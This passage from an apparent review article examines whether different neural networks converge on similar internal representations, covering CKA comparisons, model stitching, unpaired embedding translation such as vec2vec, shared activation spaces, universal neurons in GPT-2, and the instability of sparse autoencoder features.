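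Of the 78 networks, 49 were small ResNet-18s trained with a single contrastive method, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. They differed in their training images, which in many cases were synthetic. Another 11 were contrastive ResNet-50s, most of them also trained on synthetic images. The rest were 17 vision transformers and one untrained network. The weak groups therefore probably consisted largely of networks trained on few or no photographs, and there is little reason to expect such networks to represent photographs of places in similar ways. The comparison shows that they differ from good networks, but it provides much less evidence about whether good networks become more alike as they improve. The weak trend in the early CKA scores, mentioned above, was just as weak within a single modality.

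Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 image networks on 23 datasets, leaving out networks trained on specialised or synthetic images. They used CKA to check whether pairs with similar accuracy also had similar representations. On narrow datasets, such as one made up of flowers, they did, and no two accurate networks had very different representations. On ImageNet, which has varied objects and scenes, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate networks had low similarity. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied images contain more clues, including the background, so there is more than one good way to classify them. They did not correct CKA for chance, but chance can only raise the scores, so it can't explain the low similarity between accurate networks.

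The largest comparison corrects for chance. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image networks using 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each network, they measured how similar every pair of photographs was at the next-to-last layer, then broke the resulting table down into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a weight of zero or more on each dimension. One dimension might give high weights to animals, another to red things. They paired up the dimensions of every two networks one to one, scored how well the weights matched, and used shuffled photographs to set the zero point. A dimension's universality is its average score across all the other networks.

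Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same network agreed at about 0.84. The networks therefore share a good deal, but even their most widely shared dimensions are far from identical. The shared dimensions mostly separate object categories, while the unshared ones mostly reflect differences within a category, which fits what Mehrer and colleagues found across seeds. The unshared dimensions contribute just as much to a network's overall geometry as the shared ones.

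A network's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04 across 101 networks) and its number of parameters (0.08 across all 162). By this measure, image networks agree with one another but do not converge as they become more accurate or larger. All three results would make sense if agreement rises as networks go from poor to decent and then levels off, but that is only a guess, since the studies also used different images and measures.

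*Convergence Without Understanding* reports higher CKA between language models on reasoning problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved (0.897) than on those that at least 10 solved (0.830). The width effect can affect raw CKA on groups of about 200 problems, but neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems (0.645, compared with 0.584 on the easy ones), and its chance level was only about 2 per cent. In mathematics, the models agreed more on the easy problems. If models were becoming alike because they were learning to represent the world correctly, we would expect more agreement on easy problems in every subject.

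The same paper found that untrained language models had a higher CKA with each other (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). Some of this similarity may again be chance, but shuffling may not remove all of it, because an untrained network still tends to give similar vectors to texts that contain the same words. Two untrained networks can therefore agree about real properties of the input without having learned anything, so studies of language models need untrained networks as a second baseline. In Mahner and colleagues' image study, untrained networks scored close to zero, which indicates that the agreement between trained networks there comes from learning.

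### Architecture, objective and training data

Collections of ready-made networks are poorly suited to identifying the causes of agreement, because certain design choices tend to occur together. In Ciernik and colleagues' set, only networks trained to match images with captions had used the largest datasets, and every network trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, was a supervised classifier. With that caveat, the networks grouped by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size. Networks trained on captions formed one cluster, and most self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, formed another.

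That study mainly examined whether networks A and B, if more alike than A and C on one set of images, are also more alike on another. They usually are, with an average correlation of 0.756 across pairs of datasets. But results on medical images and aircraft photographs correlated poorly with those on almost every other dataset, so measured agreement between networks depends partly on the test images. Relative similarities were most stable across datasets for self-supervised networks and least stable for comparisons between caption-trained networks and supervised classifiers.

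Mahner and colleagues changed one factor at a time, as far as the available networks allowed:

| What differed | Networks | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No reliable difference |
| Task, with the same design and images | 23 | Highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for simple image processing |
| Self-supervised method | 10 | Contrastive methods higher, but not reliably |
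| Use of captions | 9 | Lowest when training used captions alone, but not reliably |
| ImageNet or ImageNet-21k | 12 | No reliable difference |
| Web dataset, with the same design and objective | 7 | Less variation than among seven networks picked at random |

They conclude that no single factor explains universality. This is a little too strong for the evidence on objectives, because the estimated effects of contrastive training and of captions were both large, and with nine or ten networks even a large effect can miss statistical significance. Universality measures how much a network has in common with the whole collection, so two networks with the same objective could be very alike and still score low because few others resemble them. These results therefore don't contradict the clusters that Ciernik and colleagues found.

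Researchers can test the effect of shared data more directly by training networks from scratch. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples. They did this with image classifiers, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and small language models. More overlap generally led to more similar representations.

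To separate the task from the data, the researchers also made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. Both networks in a pair saw the same images, but the overlap between their tasks varied. At one extreme, one network learned to name the shape and the other to name the digit. At the other extreme, both had to give shape, digit and colour together. Similarity increased with task overlap, and overlap in both task and data had the strongest effect. However, the number of possible answers also rose from 8 or 10 to 800, and a more detailed task may by itself make networks more alike. The main results use raw CKA, but differences in width can't have produced the trend because the image classifiers in these pairs had the same design.

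These experiments show what causes agreement, but they don't show that it grows with scale. They also suggest that large commercial models may resemble each other simply because many of them learn from the same web pages.

### Models of different languages

Language models trained on separate texts in different languages also form similar representations, which suggests that shared text is not the whole explanation. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied the Goldfish models, small language models that each learn from only one language. They ran translations of the same sentences through models of nine languages and compared the models' last-layer vectors. The average CKA across the 36 language pairs was 0.78, and shuffling the sentences reduced it to 0.17.

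Chance therefore does not explain most of the agreement. Some of it may still come from things other than meaning, because translations also tend to match in length and to contain the same names and numbers, and shuffling destroys those matches too. Zhou and colleagues also compared individual words with their translations, which removes the effect of sentence length. The average score was lower, at 0.36, but still clearly above the 0.03 they got after shuffling.

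This study also has some of the best evidence of convergence within one modality. CKA rose each time the training text grew, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The step from 10 to 100 megabytes also increased the network size from 39 million to 125 million parameters, but the other two steps changed only the amount of text. Models that predicted text better also tended to agree more (the correlation between prediction error and CKA was −0.43).

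Agreement between models depended more on how similar the languages' grammar was than on the quality of the models. The English and German models reached 0.82, compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and the distance between two languages' syntax was the best single predictor of agreement (correlation −0.64). Since agreement varied this way even though all the models were trained on text about the same world, that shared world can't be the only cause. The structure of the languages also contributes, and perhaps so do the topics that people write about in related languages. The Goldfish models also share a design, but the main findings held up among five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups.

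### Models that predict the results of actions

In robotics, a world model is a network that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* whether such networks become more alike as they learn the same environment. They used five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. In each model, a pretrained image network with fixed weights turned video frames into vectors, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learned to predict the next frame's vectors. The predictors all had the same basic design, but the image networks came from four families: three kinds of vision transformer (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and a convolutional ResNet.

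They chose the predictor with the best average performance as a reference, taking it after ten passes through the training data. It used a small DINOv2 network. They then measured every other predictor's neighbour overlap with the reference during training. Predictors based on SigLIP and MAE moved towards the reference in most tasks. Those based on larger DINOv2 networks were close from the beginning, and the one based on ResNet stayed far away.

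The predictors might have passed on similarities that already existed between the image networks. Li, Ma and colleagues checked this by measuring overlap between the image networks, then between the predictors after one and ten passes through the data. After one pass, overlap was usually lower between the predictors than between the image networks, but by the tenth it had often risen again. Over the same period the predictors did not generally become more like their own image networks, so the later rise seems to come from learning to predict.

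This is convergence over the course of training, but it didn't closely match how well the models performed. In the maze, the ResNet-based model succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more than the models based on larger DINOv2 networks, but had the lowest overlap with the reference. Its overlap may be low because the predictor takes in an image as a grid of patches, a format that suits vision transformers better than ResNet. When training continued for up to 50 passes through the data, overlap sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed level, though the reference was still the version from the tenth pass.

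Li, Ma and colleagues did not correct the scores by shuffling. Neighbour overlap has a low chance level, but the inputs were frames from recorded trajectories, and adjacent frames can look almost the same. Any two reasonable networks would represent such frames as neighbours. That could make the absolute scores too high, although it wouldn't by itself explain why they rose during training.

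## Whether one network can use another's representations

Similarity scores measure how similarly two networks arrange their inputs, but not whether one network can use the other's representations. Stitching tests this directly by feeding one network's representations into the other's later layers.

### Stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether separately trained image networks learn equivalent representations. It joins the lower layers of one network, the sender, to the upper layers of another, the receiver:

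1. Cut the sender $f$ after layer $i$ and keep the lower part, $f_{\le i}$. Cut the receiver $g$ after layer $j$ and keep the upper part, $g_{>j}$.
2. Put a map $T$ between the two parts.
3. Freeze the weights of both networks and fit only $T$.
4. Run new inputs through the hybrid and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

For an input $x$, the hybrid computes

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

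The map $T$ has to be simple, because a deep network could recognise the cat from scratch if the sender's layer still held most of the photograph. Success would then show only that the layer had kept the information. But $T$ also has to be flexible enough to handle the coordinate problem, or every stitch would fail. Researchers usually choose an affine map, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant. This can undo a rotation or an uneven stretch, but it can't compute much else. In a transformer, the same matrix applies to every token.

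Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that image networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, so they favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. Later work showed that such results depend heavily on how researchers fit the map. The usual method trains $T$ to make the hybrid give correct answers. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tried this method on a very easy test, stitching layers of a network to layers of the same network and checking whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. This happened in only 64 per cent of cases for ten small convolutional networks and 24 per cent for ten small vision transformers.

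Their explanation is that training pushes $T$ towards activations that the receiver would never normally produce but that happen to lead to the right answer. This is close to what Hernandez and colleagues suspected when they managed to stitch late layers into early positions. The alternative is direct matching, which ignores the task and brings the mapped representation as close as possible to the receiver's own representation of the same input:

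$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|$$

With direct matching, every layer was most similar to itself. Between separately trained networks, hybrids fitted by direct matching identified the corresponding layer in 66 per cent of cases for the convolutional networks and 12 per cent for the transformers, compared with 96 and 35 per cent for CKA.

### Relative representations

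Moschella and colleagues proposed a way in 2022 to avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gives the definition. If $E(z)$ is a network's vector for input $z$, and the anchors are $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the relative representation of $z$ is

$$r(z) = \big[\cos(E(z),E(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(E(z),E(a_k))\big]$$

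where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

The cat and car photos from the first section can serve as anchors. Suppose the original network places a dog photo at (3, 1). Its cosine is 0.99 with the cat and 0.71 with the car. In the rotated network, the same photo is at (1, 3), but its cosines with the rotated cat and car are still 0.99 and 0.71. Both networks therefore give the dog the relative representation (0.99, 0.71), and an upper part trained on such lists can use them from either network.

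This works only to the extent that the two networks have the same angles between inputs, whereas stitching can correct for differences in geometry. Both networks must also process the same anchors.

### Translation without paired examples

A text-embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, so that a search system can find passages with similar meanings. It is easy to fit a map between two models' vectors when both sets represent the same sentences. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to fit one without any such pairs. They gave their system, vec2vec, one model's vectors for a million short passages and another model's vectors for a different million, all from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The system had no information about which vectors had similar meanings.

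vec2vec translates through a common space, using small neural networks to enter and leave it. Its training combines several demands. A translated vector must be hard to distinguish from the target model's real vectors, as judged by another network trained to spot the difference. A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model must return unchanged, and so must one that goes to the other model and back. Finally, translation must preserve the dot products between vectors.

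To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest of 8,192 real target vectors belonged to the same text. Three of their five text-only models, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on the same older language model, BERT. Their vectors already matched in at least 99 per cent of cases with no translation, so these pairs show little. Between models built on different language models, untranslated vectors almost never matched, and vec2vec found the right text in 82 to 100 per cent of cases:

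| Test texts | Candidates | Right text found |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training texts | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Same source, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The top three rows cover the pairs built on different language models. CLIP, in the last row, was trained on images and their captions, but the test used only CLIP's text vectors and so did not translate between images and text.

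Jha and colleagues also emphasise the high cosine similarity between translated vectors and their targets, but this is weaker evidence. When translating vectors from the model GTR to E5, vec2vec reached an average cosine of 0.83 and found the right text 84 per cent of the time. A standard matching method, which had the advantage of access to the candidate vectors, also reached 0.83 but almost never found the right text. Vectors in some of these models evidently lie so close together that even a wrong match has a high cosine.

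The success on familiar text is strong evidence of similar geometry. If the vectors formed a round cloud, any rotation would fit as well as any other. The clouds must have irregular shapes that match closely enough to reveal which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. The drop on medical records shows that the similarity has limits, because a translation learned from Wikipedia should also work for hospital notes if the two spaces matched everywhere up to a rotation. Some of the drop may be due to medical records being hard to tell apart, since matches between E5 and the two other BERT-based models also fell, to between 46 and 60 per cent.

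vec2vec's translator is itself a neural network, and its training is unstable enough that Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces it with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The method first groups each model's vectors into clusters. It then looks for the pairing of clusters under which the similarities among them agree best:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

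Here $S^A_{ij}$ is the cosine between the centres of clusters $i$ and $j$ in model A, and $\pi$ assigns each cluster in A to one in B. The paired centres then serve as anchors for relative representations. The method uses these representations to pair each text in A with the average of a few similar texts in B, and fits a rotation to these approximate pairs. It then repeatedly applies the rotation, finds better pairs and fits the rotation again.

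Dar reports results equal to or better than vec2vec's on the same pairs of models, using 60,000 texts instead of 2 million and an ordinary processor. A near-rotation can represent far fewer mappings than a neural network can, so Dar's result makes it unlikely that vec2vec's translator created the correspondence itself. The result also fits McCann's finding that separate runs of a small language model differ mainly by a rotation.

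Jha and colleagues present their result as evidence for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Their claim that the shared structure can be learned and used without pairs is stronger than Huh and colleagues' claim, but also narrower, since it covers only networks with the same modality and training objective. The main experiments show agreement among fairly small models, with 109 to 278 million parameters, and don't test whether agreement grows with model size.

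### A common space for language models

The intermediate activations of general language models are a harder case than the vectors of embedding models, which are made for comparing texts. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a common space for these activations, which they call a Universal Activation Bus. Each model gets one linear adapter into the space and one out of it, and all the models share two small nonlinear networks that sit between the adapters. Connecting five models in every direction this way takes five pairs of adapters instead of 20 separate maps.

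They began with four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. Each model read the openings of the same texts, and the system recorded its activations at the last token, halfway through the layers. Training rewarded the adapters for reconstructing each model's own activations, for translating them into the other models' activations, and for placing different models' activations for the same text close together in the common space. This method therefore uses paired examples, unlike vec2vec.

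After training, Kim and colleagues froze the whole system and added a fifth model, OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters. They trained only OLMo's two adapters, on 100,000 positions in unlabelled text. When they compared each OLMo vector with another model's vectors for 3,600 new positions, the closest was the one for the same text more than 99.5 per cent of the time. With only 10,000 training positions, the figure was still 99.6 per cent. It fell to between 61 and 69 per cent on a separate set that contained many similar texts, drawn from nine categories such as mathematics, toxicity and emotion. The common space has fewer dimensions than OLMo's activations, and mapping the activations into it and back preserved only 73 per cent of their variance.

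Tools built for the first four models also worked on OLMo. Simple classifiers trained on the four models' vectors chose the correct category out of nine for 95 per cent of texts when given OLMo's vectors. Kim and colleagues also trained a single sparse autoencoder on the common space, giving all the models one dictionary of 32,768 features. The autoencoder describes each activation with 32 of these features. For the same text, two models shared roughly 24 of the 32, whether or not one of them was OLMo. Two random sets of 32 features would share almost none.

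The shared dictionary doesn't show that each model would have developed these features independently, because training had already pulled the models' vectors for the same text together. Replacing a model's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstruction increased the model's next-token prediction error by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for a dictionary trained on that model alone. The shared dictionary may therefore miss some of what the models represent.

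In the last experiment, which resembles stitching, Kim and colleagues translated one model's halfway activation, inserted it into another model and let the second model's upper layers predict the next token. The hybrid agreed with the second model's normal prediction in 72 to 88 per cent of cases, while the two original models agreed with each other in 59 to 67 per cent. However, the researchers replaced the activation only at the last token, so the upper layers could still use the second model's own processing of the earlier text. The test shows that a model can use another's activation at one point in a text, but not that it could work from the other model's activations alone.

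The word "universal" also needs qualifying, because the results describe models chosen for their compatibility. Before building the space, Kim and colleagues tested nine candidate models for a simple linear correspondence with Llama and rejected five. The four that passed matched the right text at least 98.6 per cent of the time, while the five that failed, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, did so at most 4.7 per cent of the time. The same models failed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. The sharp split looks more like a specific incompatibility than a gradual difference in what the models represent, though its cause is unclear. Kim and colleagues later added ten more models successfully, but all came from the families of the first four.

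### Stitching networks that encode different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks with very different internal representations can be stitched together, contrary to what Bansal and colleagues had argued. They used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one network to identify the colour and another to identify the digit. They then fitted a stitch on images where each digit always had its own colour. The colour network worked as a sender for the digit network at every layer they tried, and the hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone.

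Some information about the digit's shape might have leaked through the colour network, so the researchers removed the digits. The sender now received plain patches of colour, and the receiver was a network trained on grey digits. The hybrid scored 100 per cent at every layer. The researchers then replaced the sender with clusters of random vectors, one cluster per class, which they stitched into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. This failed at the earliest two positions but reached 97 to 100 per cent at the later four, compared with the network's 76 per cent on real photographs.

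These results are possible because ten random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some matrix can send each of them to any chosen point. The stitch can therefore send the red cluster to wherever the receiver represents zeros. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well, especially in the later layers. Accuracy fell when they spread out the random clusters until the clusters overlapped.

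Almudévar and Ortega recommend requiring success in both directions, but this would not reliably catch the problem, since stitching the digit network into the colour network also worked at some layers. That result is correct by their definition, because when colour and digit always go together, each carries all the information about the label, so the two representations are equivalent for that task. However, the networks have still learned different things about the images, since one recognises colours and the other recognises digits.

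Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching is poor evidence for a shared model of reality. Their argument is convincing for stitches fitted to a small number of labels, as in most of the older results, but much weaker against the work on language models. There, the test is to use the map to find one text among thousands that weren't used to fit it, and matching ten clusters to ten labels doesn't help with that. Random vectors would fail this test because they contain no information about the individual text. Even so, the map could match a text by its topic and wording even if the two models represent its meaning differently.

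Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, confirmed the flaw, found it in three other ways of fitting the map, including direct matching, and proposed a stricter test. In their example, the sender had learned to classify photographs from a single coloured pixel that indicated the correct class, while the receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. The two networks scored as highly similar in the deep layers under every method.

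They solve this by fitting the stitch on artificial images. To make each one, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's representation is almost the same as for a real photograph. The target for the stitch is the receiver's own response to the artificial image. If the receiver also responds to the artificial image as it does to the photograph, the stitch will work on real photographs too. If the receiver relies on information missing from the sender's representation, its responses to the two images will differ, and the stitch will learn the wrong correspondence.

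Under this test, similarity between the pixel-reading network and the normal one fell quickly to chance level, while similarity between networks that differed only in random seed fell less. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images were more similar to each other than ordinary networks were. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check these scores against. They tested only image classifiers.

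### The same output from differently organised networks

Kumar and colleagues use their two networks that draw the same skull to raise a different problem. The networks have the same architecture and are interchangeable as a whole, since each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the same colour, but they build up the picture differently. The skull is nearly symmetrical, and in the evolved network this symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so one set of weights shapes both sides. In the network that gradient descent trained to copy the picture, symmetry appears only at the output.

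Kumar and colleagues showed the difference by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while changes to the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate pieces of the network do what one piece could do, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect each other. According to their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce this kind of organisation, in large models too. If so, two networks could be interchangeable on every current input and still respond quite differently to further training.

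One objection, based on the coordinate problem, is that the trained network may be as orderly as the evolved one when viewed along different directions in its activation space. Kumar and colleagues answer this by viewing the activations along their main directions of variation and changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

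Another objection is that a network trained on a single picture has little reason to discover symmetry, and that more data might force it to. Kumar and colleagues accept that this is possible. They report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, and that GPT-4 could do both. GPT-4 may have had one procedure for addition, or enough separate procedures to cover every case. Both would produce correct answers, so the evidence for fracture in large language models remains indirect.

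*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up, and two of the same researchers worked on it. It shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks after all. The researchers train a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and reward the main network when its activations are easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns than one trained normally.

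Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a small transformer learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. Both versions of the transformer used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but the version with the extra reward reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps. This suggests that orderly representations can help a network to generalise, although neither task resembles training a large language model. The result also weakens the idea that good performance leads to one particular organisation, since changing the training method altered the organisation.

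None of this shows that ordinarily trained networks differ from one another. Kumar and colleagues compared gradient descent with evolution, and two networks trained by gradient descent might be disorganised in similar ways. *Learning the identity* (2026) gives a simple example. In networks trained to return their input unchanged, individual layers often change the input substantially and the changes cancel out, even though every layer could leave it alone. Gradient descent favours characteristic solutions of this kind from many different starting points. Networks can therefore resemble each other because the same training method produced them, even when the task would allow a quite different solution.

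## Whether networks learn the same features

Two networks can represent the same inputs with the same distances between them and still break them down into different properties. Suppose both networks record how large an animal is and how tame it is. Network A has one neuron for size and one for tameness. In network B, one neuron adds the two quantities, the other subtracts tameness from size, and both divide the result by √2. B's space is a mirror image of A's, so the distances between animals are the same and all five similarity measures described earlier give a perfect score. Yet if size and tameness vary independently and by the same amount, no neuron in B has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in A.

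Feature universality, the claim that different networks learn the same individual features, requires more than similar geometry. It is also harder to test, because researchers must first decide which directions in a network's space count as features. The simplest choice is to treat every neuron as a feature, but a network can represent a property such as size or tameness as a direction without having a neuron for it. The main alternative is to learn a dictionary of directions with a sparse autoencoder.

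### Neurons that recur

The early evidence came from image networks. Besides the curve detectors mentioned earlier, researchers found detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in several networks. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched a collection of vision models for neurons that respond to the same things, and called the ones they found Rosetta neurons. These results show that some neurons recur across networks, but not how common this is.

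Gurnee and colleagues measured it for language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in seed and ran 100 million tokens of text through each. For every neuron in the first copy, they looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so even the best match for an unremarkable neuron may look fairly good. As a control, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the space and turns every neuron into an arbitrary blend, and searched again. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two searches:

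$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $m$ runs over the other four copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a blend. If two copies shared a space but not individual neurons, the excess would be close to zero.

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1.23 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small met it. These figures are low, given that the networks compared had the same design and training data. Model size alone does not explain the differences, because Pythia-160M is nearly as small as GPT-2 small but has about as few universal neurons as GPT-2 medium.

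The neurons that do recur are unusually easy to interpret. They are inactive on most text and occasionally respond strongly, as one would expect of a neuron with a single function. The most common type responds to one word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to the token's position in the text, to negation or plurals, or to places in Canada or Japan.

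Some universal neurons are easier to describe by their effects. One raises the probability of every number between 1700 and 2050, numbers that are usually years. Others lower the probability of a group of tokens, and in all five copies of the model these neurons become common only in the last layers. A few make the model's predictions more or less certain without changing which tokens are most likely, and some effectively switch off an attention head.

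Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74 per cent a quarter of the way through, 5.56 per cent at the halfway point and 5.71 per cent at three quarters. Most universal neurons had therefore formed before the first measurement, but the study doesn't show when. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90 per cent in the last two layers. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because Nandan, Chou and colleagues judged universality against one other copy at a time.

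They also switched neurons off by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons, about 5 per cent of the total, changed the model's predictions far more than removing all the others. It would be surprising if GPT-2 could work almost as well without 95 per cent of its neurons, and the paper doesn't explain how it could. The first layer may partly explain the result, since removing universal neurons there did by far the most damage. Many universal neurons in the earliest layers identify individual words, so without them every later layer receives less information about which words are in the text. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than others, so switching one off removes more of the signal.

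### How a dictionary of features works

Most neurons in one network have no close counterpart in another, perhaps because neurons are the wrong unit to compare. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions are not all perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. A single neuron then contributes to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars.

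A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the underlying directions. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder first gives every feature in the dictionary a strength of zero or more. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by those strengths. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. ReLU autoencoders keep most strengths at zero by penalizing the total strength, whereas TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest strengths. A dictionary for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations might hold 16,384 features and use 64 at a time.

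To compare two dictionaries of the same network, researchers usually measure the cosine between the features' directions and count a pair as the same feature if the cosine is at least 0.7. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions almost never have a cosine that high. The criterion is still fairly loose, because an equal blend of the original feature and an unrelated one would pass, with a cosine of 0.71 to the original.

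Researchers cannot compare two different networks this way because of the coordinate problem. Instead, they run the same text through both and pair the features whose strengths rise and fall together.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method and also tested whether features that lie close together in one model, as those for "king" and "queen" might, have counterparts that lie close together in the other. They treated the paired features' decoder directions as two matched sets of points and compared the sets with RSA and SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards directions with little variance.

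SVCCA gave a similarity of 0.70 between features from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave only 0.195, still far above the 0.0004 for random pairings. Unlike RSA, SVCCA can undo uneven stretching, so the features probably occupy similar spaces without having very similar distances between them. In the two Pythia models, groups of features about a single topic also matched well. The 24 features about emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. In a comparison of two Gemma models, features about countries did not reliably score higher than random pairings.

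These scores cover only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and cases where several features matched the same one. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs, and only 7 per cent for two versions of Llama 3. The main comparisons were also between models in the same family, because the method needs models that split text into the same tokens. The results support a claim about how some features relate to one another, and Lan and colleagues don't claim that the models have identical features.

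### Dictionaries that disagree about one network

The unmatched majority of features may not reflect a difference between the networks, because two dictionaries trained on a single network also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the 32,768 features one to one to maximise total similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. With dictionaries of 131,072 features for the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

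Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but not a list of the features the network truly uses.

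Dictionaries learned by ReLU autoencoders agreed more than those learned by TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the study used a different network and smaller dictionaries, and it required only the decoder directions to match. Many features reappeared in almost every dictionary and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between.

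Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

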